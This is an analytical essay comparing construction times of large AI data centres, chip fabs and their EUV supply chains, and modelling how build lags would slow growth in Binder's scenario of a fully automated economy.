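Work on Colossus 2 began in early 2025, again with an existing building, a warehouse of a million square feet. It has at least three published build times. SpaceX's share prospectus gives 91 days, as ekavc notes in *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*. The industry analysts Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, give six months for about 200 megawatts, but they count only to 22 August, when 119 chillers were on site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first working cluster to about 19 October, nearly eight months after land clearing began. The 91 days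 can't cover the whole job, unless the count stops at the first few racks of chips.

The table uses Epoch's dates for both sites.

| Stage | Months since work began | IT power (megawatts) | Average added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 4.3 | 139 | 32 |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | 7.7 | 239 | 31 |
| Colossus 2, April 2026 | 13.2 | 490 | 37 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 15.5 | 946 | 61 |

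xAI didn't repeat its four-month build. The first part of Colossus 2 was 1.7 times as large as the first part of Colossus 1 and took 1.8 times as long, so xAI was adding power at almost exactly the same rate. Then the rate nearly doubled. For an economy trying to expand, the last column matters more than the wait for the first chips, and by that measure xAI did better the second time.

Colossus 2 was still built much more slowly than promised. In September 2025 Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* suggested that a gigawatt was possible within three months. In January 2026 Musk announced the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and said it would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. But Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite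 images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI usually assumes that cooling and other equipment add 40 percent to the IT power of a site like this, which gives Colossus 2 about 690 megawatts of total power in April. It passed a gigawatt by the middle of June. Epoch's latest estimate, from the end of November, is 1,246 megawatts of IT power, the most of any known AI data centre.

xAI got its electricity quickly by avoiding the grid. In mid-2025 it bought a disused power plant just across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for up to a year without a permit. It rented many of the turbines. In April 2026 civil rights and environmental groups sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines illegally. The company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects and counted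 59 turbines on the site in May. A large grid connection came much later. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*, reports that Musk announced one on 29 November 2026, 21 months after work began.

### How other builders compare

Epoch AI measures construction time from when land clearing becomes visible or a permit shows that work has begun. It records first power when documents or images show the site operating, and a second milestone when total power reaches one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five sites would reach one gigawatt in the first seven months of 2026.

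| Site and owner | Start to first power | Forecast for one gigawatt, made in November 2025 | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, xAI | 8 months | February 2026 (12 months) | By June 2026 (15 months) |
| New Carlisle, Amazon | 16 months | January 2026 (23 months) | March 2026 (25 months) |
| Abilene, Oracle | 16 months | July 2026 (25 months) | About November 2026 (29 months) |
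| Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | About 2½ years | March 2026 (about 3 years) | Not reached |
| Prometheus, Meta | Not comparable | May 2026 (8.7 years) | Probably not reached |
| Ridgeland, Amazon | Unclear; power by May 2026 | After 2026 (3.6 years) | Not reached |

The outcomes come from Epoch's later estimates of IT power, plus 20 percent for Amazon's sites and 40 percent for Colossus 2 and Abilene. The forecast durations for the last three sites come from Aigazine's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus II Reaches 1 GW in Just One Year*, whose figures match Epoch's forecasts. Aigazine presented xAI's 12 months as an achievement, but it was a projection. The 8.7 years for Prometheus overstate the time spent building for AI. Meta began the site as an ordinary data centre in 2017 and turned it over to AI only in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers*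 (2026).

None of the five sites met its forecast, even though the forecasts already drew on permits and visible progress. New Carlisle came closest, at about two months late, and two of the others had probably not reached a gigawatt by the end of November. Some of the apparent delay may come from Epoch correcting its own estimates, since it had called the Microsoft site a borderline case.

xAI was clearly the fastest, though by less than the early reports suggested. Ontiveros and colleagues compared its six months with 15 for the builders of Abilene. At around 900 megawatts of IT power, the comparison is 15.5 months for Colossus 2 against 25 for New Carlisle, so xAI was about 1.6 times as fast. Amazon still reached a gigawatt first, because it had started a year earlier.

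The measured build time also depends on the chosen starting point. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch dates land clearing to February 2024 and working buildings to June 2025, 16 months later. Part of xAI's lead comes from starting with a warehouse, which left it no land to clear for its main building and no roof to put up.

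Epoch AI lists several uncertainties in its data. High-resolution images are sporadic, companies mean different things by "operational", and the true cooling capacity can be twice or half what its model estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where Epoch lacks better evidence, it also assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. It used a similar rule at New Carlisle, so a crew that fitted out its buildings in 100 days could look no faster than an average one.

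### Later buildings on the same site

Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. It is a good place to look for serial repetition because the developer, Crusoe, put up eight buildings there, each with about 103 megawatts of IT power. Thousands of people worked around the clock on the first two, and Crusoe announced that they were operational 12 months after the structures began to rise. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* calls this the fastest timeline Cleanview had measured.

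Crusoe began the third and fourth buildings in March 2025 and planned to finish them in another 12 months. Cleanview reports that they still weren't online in June 2026, about 15 months after work began. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) dates the start of operations to late May, which would still be two months late. Crusoe built this pair more slowly than the first two buildings, even though it used the same design on the next plot.

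Capacity at Abilene nevertheless grew faster. By Epoch's estimates, the first two buildings came online 16 and 19 months after land clearing began, and the remaining six came online between late May and early November 2026. Crusoe worked on several buildings at once, so, like the Richmond shipyard, it could raise its output without getting any closer to its record construction speed.

Parts of the site went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting cited by Cleanview. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres, including gas plants but not chips, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, while Cleanview gives $9–11 billion as typical for a building without its own power plant.

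At New Carlisle, Amazon's first 16 buildings took a year and ten months to go from foundations to operation. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) assumes the next 14 will take the same time, which would bring them into service in March 2028. This suggests that Epoch sees no strong reason to expect Amazon to build faster with practice.

### A wider sample

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers a much larger sample of 138 American projects due to open in 2025, which make up about 82 percent of the capacity added that year. SynMax sells satellite monitoring to energy and data-centre planners. Meta had the fastest single project. It installed chips inside climate-controlled tents, with prefabricated power and cooling, while the permanent buildings were still going up. But Meta's 11 projects in the sample took longer to build, on average, than the industry average.

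SynMax takes this as evidence that speed depends on the construction method rather than the company. That is plausible, but Meta already had the method and evidently didn't build all its sites as quickly. SynMax also describes the tents as a specialised option with greater operational risk, which is a reason not to use them everywhere. Epoch AI's data also suggest that Meta's speed varies between sites. The entries for Hyperion, a much larger Meta site, begin in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects no computing there until January 2028.

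SynMax's main finding is that the median build time has fallen by five months. This would be the best available evidence that ordinary builds are getting faster, but it has several weaknesses. SynMax measures the fall against the assumptions in planners' older models, which may have been wrong about earlier builds too. It leaves extreme delays and the fastest tent projects out of the median, and it doesn't publish the median itself. It also sells the forecasts it tells planners they need. Epoch's data are more open but don't include a median for earlier years that could confirm or refute SynMax's figure.

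The review also leaves out projects that never broke ground. Developers once said that nearly 600 American projects, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, would open in 2026. By April, SynMax thought about 200 projects, totalling 10 gigawatts, were likely to do so.

### The queue for power

Most data centres used to get their electricity by applying to the local utility. As applications multiplied between 2022 and 2024, the wait in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, Cleanview reports, and Ohio's largest utility stopped accepting requests. Archdesk's *Global AI Data Center Construction 2026* cites waits of about eight years in London and ten in Amsterdam for a new 50-megawatt site. Some of this demand comes from what GlobeSt calls "phantom data centers", which seek a share of the power without firm plans to build, much as wartime manufacturers exaggerated their needs to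 get more steel.

Builders in a hurry decided to generate their own power, but soon faced another queue, for turbines. Lead times for combined-cycle gas turbines, the efficient kind that utilities use, rose to as long as seven years. Cleanview says the three largest manufacturers, which had suffered from a glut in the early 2000s, chose to raise prices rather than expand much. Crusoe instead bought smaller turbines derived from jet engines, ordering ten in December 2024 and 19 more the following June. Other developers did the same, and lead times for the smaller turbines grew quickly too.

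The next builders had to find other kinds of power equipment. For the second Stargate site, at Shackelford in Texas, the developer Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines. A third project chose fuel cells, at a scale nobody had tried before, and a data centre in New Jersey turned to a Norwegian maker of cruise-ship engines. The basic method was easy to copy, but each project that used it made equipment scarcer for the next builder.

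xAI's turbines show how much one record-holder can take. By September 2025 it accounted for 67 percent of the order book of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a turbine rental company. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, about 425 megawatts remained for anyone else, and they expected xAI to want that as well. It would have been hard for even one rival to rent its way to a gigawatt from the same firm.

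Transformers are another bottleneck. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, an article by an industry vendor, gives lead times of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear. If xAI had ordered a transformer on the day it began Colossus 2, a 128-week wait would have put delivery in August 2027, more than a year after the site passed a gigawatt. An eight-month build is possible only with equipment that somebody ordered earlier, had in stock or was willing to rent, so build time does not include the wait for new equipment.

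Many projects have fallen behind schedule. Introl cites a projection by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30 to 50 percent of the data centres due in 2026 will be late. Archdesk reports that only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts due that year were under construction when Sightline counted. Shackelford had no IT power online in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026). Microsoft's largest site, in Wisconsin, opened its first phase in about April 2026, only a month later than Epoch had forecast. However, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) moves the site's expected completion from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

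Permitting problems and local moratoriums also hold up projects. In March 2026 New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline for the fuel-cell project, and the New Jersey site has repeatedly failed to get an air permit. Introl counts 54 local moratoriums, which have blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. Crusoe, by contrast, got its permit for a 360-megawatt power plant in Texas within six days.

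### Capacity and typical build times

Despite the queues, the largest sites have grown very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Better chips account for the difference. Colossus 1 was the largest site in September 2024, with 100,000 chips, and by the end of November 2026 Colossus 2 had the computing capacity of almost 1.5 million of those chips.

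These are records too, and the total built each year has grown less. SynMax estimates that the US added about 11 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and, as of April, expected it to add about 10 in 2026. Its count covers data centres of all kinds, so the AI share could still be rising. But American builders as a group don't seem to be finishing more capacity each year, even though the best of them are finishing larger sites.

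Typical build times, measured from the start of work, have probably fallen a little, if SynMax's figure of five months is roughly right. The large sites in Epoch's data suggest less progress. New Carlisle and Abilene both took 16 months to reach first power, and later buildings there were not clearly faster. The waits for a grid connection and for major equipment have lengthened, often by more than five months. For a builder who joins those queues today, the whole process from decision to operation has probably become slower. Nothing suggests that ordinary builders are approaching the four months that Colossus 1 took.

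Optimists can point to SpaceX's plans. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that the company has 3.6 gigawatts under construction at several sites and now aims for about 13 in 2027. They have identified more than 9 gigawatts of possible capacity and think the target is achievable. It would exceed all the capacity American data-centre builders added in 2025, so success would be by far the strongest evidence yet for stacking. Musk's earlier targets for Colossus 2 are a reason to expect delays. But even if SpaceX finished only half of the 13 gigawatts in a year, it would add about five times as much capacity as Colossus 2 has since early 2025.

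### How far the test applies

Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4 percent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch, twice its earlier share. That is far less than the 40 percent that went to war production in 1942, but it was enough to cause waits of several years for turbines. An industry can face shortages even when it is a small part of the economy if it needs products that very few companies make.

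This may reflect suppliers' caution more than the limits of what they could do. Turbine makers held back from expanding because they feared the boom would end. Government finance like Alcoa's during the war might have persuaded them to expand. Robots might also have filled some of the 439,000 construction jobs that Introl says the industry can't fill. The boom is therefore a fair test of stacking with today's labour and incentives, but a weaker test of what an automated economy could do.

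In other ways data centres make the test too easy. They are simpler to build than mines or chip plants, and the fastest builders used facilities that other companies had left behind, which any country has in limited supply. These included a closed appliance factory and a disused power station. SoftBank's Stargate site at Lordstown, Ohio, likewise has a former Foxconn plant with a substation already connected, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

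Most of what goes into a data centre also arrives ready-made. Epoch estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. xAI could install about 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 by June 2026 because the factories that made them already existed.

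## Plants that must exist before other plants can be built

If the chip factories hadn't existed, xAI would have had to wait for somebody to build them. The builders would have needed machines from other factories, and some of those machines contain parts that only one company makes. *Serial dependence* means that one plant can't be built, or can't start work, until another is running. The *critical path* of a buildout is the chain of dependent steps that takes longest, and the buildout can't take less time than that chain. Speeding up a step outside the critical path doesn't finish the buildout any sooner.

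### Five plants in a row

Suppose a buildout needs five plants, and work on each can begin only when the one before it is running. At a typical 24 months each, the chain takes ten years. If every builder matched a record of five months, the chain would take 25 months.

The second figure is very unlikely to be reached by luck. In the lognormal example, about one build in 1,200 takes five months or less. If build times are independent, the chance of five such builds in a row is the fifth power of that, or about one in two quadrillion. Build times won't be independent if all five plants have the same backer, but even if half of the variation comes from causes the plants share, the chance is only about one in a million.

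Good and bad luck also tend to cancel out when build times are added together. The median build in the example takes 24 months, but the average is 27 because the slow builds are further from the median than the fast ones. The chain of five averages 136 months, a little over 11 years, and four chains in five take between 8 and 15 years. The fastest of 1,000 such chains would typically take about five years. The record chain is therefore only about twice as fast as the median chain, while the record single plant is five times as fast as the median plant.

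The chain would take about two years if robots and better planning cut the average build to five months, but a single record build is little evidence that they could.

### The chipmaking chain

To make the most advanced chips, factories use *extreme ultraviolet* (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it buys their mirrors and other optics from a single supplier, the German company Zeiss SMT. New chip capacity can therefore depend on an optics factory, a machine factory and a chip factory, in that order.

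*Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, from Tom's Hardware, gives newer figures than VerWey's. They come from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on almost 300 fabs. The table shows both sets of figures in months.

| Region | VerWey, construction to production, 1990–2020 | Exyte, construction | Exyte, permits, design and construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (VerWey: all the Americas) | 24 | 24 | 38 |
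| Europe (VerWey: with the Middle East) | 23 | 24 | 34 |
| South-East Asia | 26 | 16 | 23 |
| Taiwan | 21 | 13 | 19 |

Builders in Taiwan and South-East Asia look much faster in Exyte's figures than in VerWey's. They may have sped up, and Exyte credits Taiwan's lead partly to crews working around the clock. But Exyte may measure the time until a fab is ready to start making wafers, while VerWey measures the time until it starts making them.

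C.C. Wei, the chairman of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, gives a longer time than either. According to SemiWiki, he told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to reach full output. TSMC's own plans are a little quicker. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that in October 2026 the company announced another fab in the city of Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. TSMC may have started work before the announcement, and it already has a cluster of fabs in Tainan to draw on.

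Permits usually have to come before construction, and CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites 12 to 18 months to permit larger American fabs. Design can overlap with construction. In Exyte's American figures, permits and design take up to 20 months, but construction starts in month 14.

An EUV machine arrives more than a year after a chipmaker orders it, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. ASML spent about 22 weeks of that assembling and testing the machine in its clean rooms, and is trying to cut this to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. Most of the wait is therefore for parts or for a place in the queue.

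The optics are the parts whose production is slowest to expand. Zeiss needs months to produce one EUV mirror. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that Zeiss can build the complete optical systems at only two sites. To check the largest mirrors, Zeiss uses a vacuum chamber that has more than 100,000 parts. Zeiss broke ground on an expansion of its main site, at Oberkochen, in May 2022 and moved into a new office building there in July 2026, and more buildings are to open in stages (Zeiss, 2026).

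Installing the lithography machine at the fab takes 250 engineers six months, according to *Supply chain geometry*, an anonymous web page. It is a weak source, but the six-month figure is consistent with heise online's *Lithography systems*, which says that chips from a new production line reach shops more than a year after the machine arrives.

| Step | Time | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
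| Expand the optics factory | Four years to the first building at Oberkochen | Permits and a site |
| Make the mirrors | Months | Space and measuring equipment |
| Assemble and test the machine | 22 weeks, falling to 15 or 16 | Optics and other parts |
| Build the fab | 13 to 24 months | Permits; no machines needed yet |
| Install the machine | About 6 months | Both the fab and the machine |
| Reach full production | 1 to 2 years | The first installed machines |

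The fourth step can overlap with the first three. If ASML has spare machines, a chipmaker can order them when work on the fab begins, and they will arrive about when the building is ready. The fab is then on the critical path, so building it faster allows chip production to start sooner.

By July 2026, though, ASML had sold nearly all the EUV machines it could make in 2027. A chipmaker ordering one now might well finish its building before the machine arrives.

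The chain is longest if Zeiss must first put up a new building. If that takes four years, as it did at Oberkochen, the whole chain takes between six and seven and a half years. The other steps are making the mirrors (six months, which is a guess), assembling the machine (four months), installing it (six months) and reaching full production (one to two years). Building the fab at record speed would save no time, because the chipmaker could build it twice over while waiting for the machine.

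Four years may be longer than Zeiss needs. It began the expansion before the AI boom and may not have been in much of a hurry.

### Starting at every level at once

Builders rarely have to finish one plant before starting the next, because plants at almost every level already exist. Today's steelworks can supply beams for a new steelworks, a new machine factory and a new fab in the same month. If builders start all five plants in the example together, they wait only for the slowest, which typically takes 43 months. Building the five one after another takes an average of 136 months.

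Chipmakers and their suppliers are now expanding at the same time. TSMC is building nearly 20 fabs around the world, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *台積電全球近20座廠建置中* (2026), while ASML and Zeiss are adding capacity. Chinese solar firms also expanded all four stages of production at once, although polysilicon held back the other three for a time.

Existing plants can also produce more before any new ones open. TSMC is converting some older production lines to its more advanced 3-nanometre process, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). The company has little choice in the short run, because TrendForce reports that it expects its 2026 capital spending ($52–56 billion, according to SemiWiki) to add little to output that year and only marginally more in 2027. ASML also sells upgrades that let machines already in fabs process more wafers.

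A new plant therefore has to wait for another plant to be built only if existing suppliers have no spare output for it, or if it needs a kind of machine that nobody makes yet.

### Delay and rate of output

A manufacturer can deliver many machines a year even when the delay between order and delivery is long. Each EUV machine arrives more than a year after it is ordered, yet ASML planned to make about 65 of its standard type in 2026, more than one a week.

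A simple formula, known as Little's law, connects the two:

number in progress = rate of output × time each one takes.

If ASML makes 65 machines a year and each takes 22 weeks, it would have 27 or 28 machines in its clean rooms at any time. If it cut the time to 15.5 weeks and kept the same number in progress, it could make about 92 a year. It could also make 92 a year at the old pace if it had room for 39 machines at once. Either way, it would need enough optics for 92 machines a year.

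Binder uses the second option to answer the worry that chips could hold back an automated economy, writing in a comment (as djbinder) that "you can compensate for longer lead times by increasing sector production". If transformers take two years to make instead of one, an economy can get as many per year by having twice as many in production at once. Binder adds that chipmaking needs only a small share of the economy's physical capital, so enlarging it wouldn't cost much.

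The reply is right about an industry that has already expanded, but the expansion itself takes time because it is subject to the same delay. If an industry doubles every year and its machines take two years to arrive, it has to order enough today for an industry four times its present size. It can do this if its suppliers can fill the order and somebody will pay in advance.

How long the expansion takes depends heavily on how many factories exist at the start. Suppose a factory can make the equipment for one more factory like itself every six months, and the new factory opens a year after its equipment is ready. The owners want to add 50 factories.

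| Factories at the start | Time to add 50 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18 months |
| 1 | 6 years |

The delay is the same in both rows. With 100 factories, half of them can equip all 50 new ones in the first six months. A single factory has to equip a second, then a third, and each new one must open before it can equip others. Even if all output goes to expansion, there are only nine factories after three and a half years.

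Binder's reply therefore works well for steel, cement, trucks and most machinery, since thousands of plants already make them and could divert output to expansion. It works less well for goods that come from one or two sites.

### Single suppliers and first machines

ASML has increased its output quickly for a company that has only one supplier of optics. In April 2026 it expected to ship 60 standard EUV machines that year, 25 percent more than in 2025, according to a news report posted on SemiWiki. By July, ASML (2026) had raised that forecast to around 65 and planned a 30 percent increase for 2027. It is considering a further increase of at least 30 percent for 2028, which would bring output to about 110 machines.

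ASML still can't keep up with demand. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that some customers have already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. If the economy doubled every year, as in Binder's growth model, demand for machines might also double each year and reach 260 in 2028, more than twice the planned 110.

ASML's *2025 Annual Report* says that Zeiss's production capacity limits the number of lithography machines ASML can make. ASML has tried to solve this by financing Zeiss. At the end of 2025, Zeiss SMT owed ASML €1.91 billion in loans, and ASML had paid another €1.19 billion in advance for optics. Alcoa's wartime expansion suggests that such financing can work, but loans don't shorten the time it takes to make a mirror.

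Zeiss disputes that it will be a bottleneck, and an executive said the company could expand further if needed (van Gerven, 2026, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*). Zeiss may be able to meet the demand it expects, which is far below a doubling every year. But van Gerven notes that Zeiss has held up EUV production twice before, when chipmakers first adopted the machines in volume and again during the pandemic.

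Chipmaking equipment costs little relative to the whole economy, but a cheap part can stop a production line as completely as an expensive one. Because the equipment costs so little, an economy could afford to pay almost anything to expand Zeiss, including building several duplicate factories at once. Those factories would need more measuring chambers and more people who know how to make the mirrors. ASML says in its annual report that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and usually can't be hired from other industries. AI might make up for the shortage of engineers more easily than it could shorten the months of work on a mirror.

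Binder acknowledges not having studied chips in detail and says that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck. Binder's model divides the economy into about 400 sectors, so it can show plenty of machinery in total while one essential kind is missing.

An economy short of EUV machines could also use older kinds of chips, which can be made without them. These chips would use more electricity for the same work, but they would probably be good enough for many robots and factory controls. America's wartime rubber programme dealt with its equipment shortage in a similar way, by making butadiene from alcohol.

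When a machine is the first of its kind, the sector that makes it has no existing output to expand. ASML's first prototype EUV machine appeared in 2010 with a one-watt light source, which ASML says was enough for customers to explore the technology but too weak for volume production. Building more copies of that prototype would not have let chipmakers start volume production.

The newest type, High-NA, prints finer patterns. Its research and development took a quarter of a century and involved about 1,200 partners, according to Zeiss. The last stages were much quicker. Zeiss delivered the first main set of optics in July 2023, ASML shipped the first machine that December, and engineers had successful test images by spring 2024 (Zeiss, 2024). But no company shipped high-volume processors made with High-NA machines until Intel did in July 2026, 31 months after ASML shipped the first machine.

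AI could greatly shorten the research, but nobody knows by how much. An AI-run economy that copied existing machines could skip it.

A company that is new to an industry is in a similar position, even if others have the technology. Musk, for example, plans to build Terafab, a huge chip complex in Texas. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects it to take five to ten years. Wei's "no shortcuts" remark was also about Terafab, and TSMC has an interest in discouraging a rival, but his estimate of two to three years for construction is close to VerWey's averages, which come from hundreds of fabs. Terafab will test whether Musk can repeat his data-centre speed at a plant with far more complicated equipment.

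### From a finished building to full production

Build times usually end at first production or earlier, but a new plant may take a long time after that to reach full output. Engineers first have to commission it, which means testing each system and then running all the systems together. A large fab has about 2,000 machines with an average of 50 connections each, according to Semiconductor Digest, which makes about 100,000 connections to check. Engineers then have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by adjusting hundreds of production steps, and some of what they learn is never written down.

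The time a fab needs to reach full production limits how much time a record build can save. At the midpoints of Wei's ranges, a fab takes 30 months to build and another 18 to reach full production. Cutting construction to six months would make it five times as fast, but the fab would reach full production only twice as fast, in 24 months instead of 48.

| | Construction (months) | Reaching full production (months) | Total (months) |
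|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fab | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Construction five times faster | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Both five times faster | 6 | 3.6 | 9.6 |

The bottom row would be very hard to achieve. Sokolsky quotes an estimate that a complex chip spends 14 to 24 weeks on the production line. Engineers who wait for the results of one batch before starting the next can therefore complete only three to five batches in 18 months. In 3.6 months they could barely complete one. They don't always have to wait, since they can test wafers partway through production and run many experiments side by side, but some faults show up only in finished chips.

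Other industries have this problem too. France's N4 reactors, for example, took a long time to enter commercial operation. Simple assembly plants and data centres should need much less time, though even these can have faults to fix, as at Abilene.

Some commissioning can overlap with construction. Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, recommends testing a detailed digital model of a fab before building the real one. Exyte sells this kind of work, but the idea is sensible, and more capable AI should make such models more accurate. A chipmaker can also open part of a fab while crews fit out the rest.

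The next plant in a chain does not always have to wait for the plant before it to reach full production. ASML needed only one set of High-NA optics to build its first machine, and it shipped the machine five months after Zeiss delivered the main part. A plant that needs a single machine from its supplier can go ahead as soon as that machine works, but one that needs hundreds has to wait until the supplier can make them in volume.

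## How build times affect the growth of an automated economy

Waiting for suppliers, construction and commissioning would slow an automated economy, as it does today's. In Damon Binder's growth model, build times have little effect once such an economy is growing steadily, but a large effect while it is getting started.

### From industrial accounts to a growth rate

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts from *input-output tables*, the American government's record of what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, might show how much electricity, ore and machining the smelters bought. Binder says the latest detailed tables cover 2017, and uses them to calculate a growth rate in four steps.

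1. For each of 398 sectors, Binder works out which goods it uses up to produce a dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
2. Other official tables show how much plant and equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out. Binder adds the roads, water systems and public power stations that industry depends on, which brings the total to about $34 trillion.
3. Robots and computers replace every worker. A robot body costs $30,000, and a server that costs $425,000 with its share of the data centre replaces more than a hundred workers. Production methods otherwise stay the same.
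4. The economy stops producing for consumers and puts all its output into more plant. Binder then finds the mix of industries that can keep growing fastest together.

The result is the *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. With only one good, it takes a line of algebra. Suppose that producing a dollar of goods a year uses up *a* dollars of the same goods and requires *b* dollars of plant, and that a fraction *d* of the plant wears out each year. Whatever is left after inputs and repairs becomes new plant, so the economy grows at a rate of

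*g* = (1 − *a*)/*b* − *d*.

If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.07, then *g* is about 0.79 a year. These inputs are invented, but 0.79 is also Binder's central result for factories that run around the clock. Growth at that rate, compounded continuously, doubles the economy every 10.5 months. If factories kept to their present hours, the rate would be 0.56 and the economy would double every 15 months.

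In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17 percent of output and construction 20 percent, compared with 1 percent and 5 percent in the United States now.

### Adding the construction lag

The analysis so far assumes that new plant starts producing as soon as it is made. To account for construction time, Binder starts from the mistaken figure of 168 days for Tesla's Shanghai factory and supposes that robots could cut build times to three to six months.

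The model uses the *construction lag*, the average time that resources spend in a build before they produce anything, rather than the build time itself. In a six-month build, the first steel is tied up for six months and the last machine for almost no time. If spending is spread evenly over the build, the average lag is three months, half the build time.

The effect on growth is easiest to see with one good. Plant that opens today came from the output of an earlier date, when the economy was smaller by a factor of exp(*g* × lag). The growth rate of 0.79 shrinks by the same factor, which gives

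*g* × exp(*g* × lag) = 0.79.

This has no simple solution, but a computer or a little trial and error will find *g* for any lag.

| Build time | Lag (years) | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.79 | 10.5 |
| 6 months | 0.25 | 0.67 | 12.4 |
| 10 months (Shanghai, to "production ready") | 0.42 | 0.61 | 13.6 |
| 2 years | 1 | 0.49 | 17.1 |
| 27.7 months (average large American factory) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 18.0 |
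| 4 years | 2 | 0.37 | 22.2 |

Longer build times slow growth much less than proportionally. Lengthening every build from six months to four years, an eightfold increase, raises the doubling time by less than 80 percent. Each extra month of build time adds seven to ten days to the doubling time. Builders start each generation of plants before the previous one opens, so in a steadily growing economy some plants are always opening.

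Correcting the Shanghai figure from six months to ten therefore adds about five weeks to the doubling time. Even if robots built no faster than American contractors do now, the economy would double every year and a half.

Waiting still costs far more than it does today. Binder notes that with a 5 percent cost of capital, a two-year lag adds about 10 percent to the effective cost of plant. In the bottom row of the table, the same lag more than doubles that cost.

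### The full model

Binder's own calculation uses one lag for buildings and other structures and another for equipment. The doubling times below follow from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| Lag for structures (years) | Lag for equipment (years) | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 10.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 14.6 |
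| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 18.1 |

The one-good equation gives nearly the same results. The two lags in the last row average 1.25 years, for which the equation gives 0.45 instead of 0.46. The results are close because structures and equipment have roughly equal weight in a fast-growing economy.

Binder's summary estimate assumes average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment. A six-month lag means a build time of a year under the halving rule, which is longer than Tesla took in Shanghai, so the estimate doesn't depend on matching the record Binder cites. The estimate also doubles the cost of mining and fossil fuels. The resulting growth rate is 0.59 a year, or a doubling every 14 months.

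Other assumptions matter at least as much as build time. Running factories around the clock instead of at their present hours saves more than four months per doubling, about as much as cutting build times from 15 months to zero. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four-hour batteries, at the costs expected for 2030, would reduce the rate without lags from 0.79 to 0.45, which is about the same slowdown as in the last row of the table.

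People would also want to consume some of the output. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months. A standard economic formula for weighing present against future consumption cuts the summary estimate from 0.59 to 0.32, which implies a doubling time of 2.2 years. Lags lengthen the doubling time by a smaller proportion in an economy that saves less. If the one-good economy reinvests half as much, a one-year lag raises its doubling time from 21 months to 28, adding about as many months as it would with full reinvestment.

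### Getting started

Steady growth comes only after a transition, because today's economy makes too few machines and too much of everything else. Binder modelled that transition with 71 broader sectors. In the model, an imaginary planner decides what to build but can't let people's consumption fall below its present level.

Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. Metal and machinery production can double within months, because both start from a small share of output. Energy takes longer because the sector is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output. With factories running around the clock, energy output first doubles after 2.4 years without lags, and after about four years with lags that Binder considers realistic.

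| Most that the economy invests | Lag | First doubling of energy (years) | Second doubling (further years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 6 months | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 1 year | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 50% of output | None | 2.6 | 1.9 |
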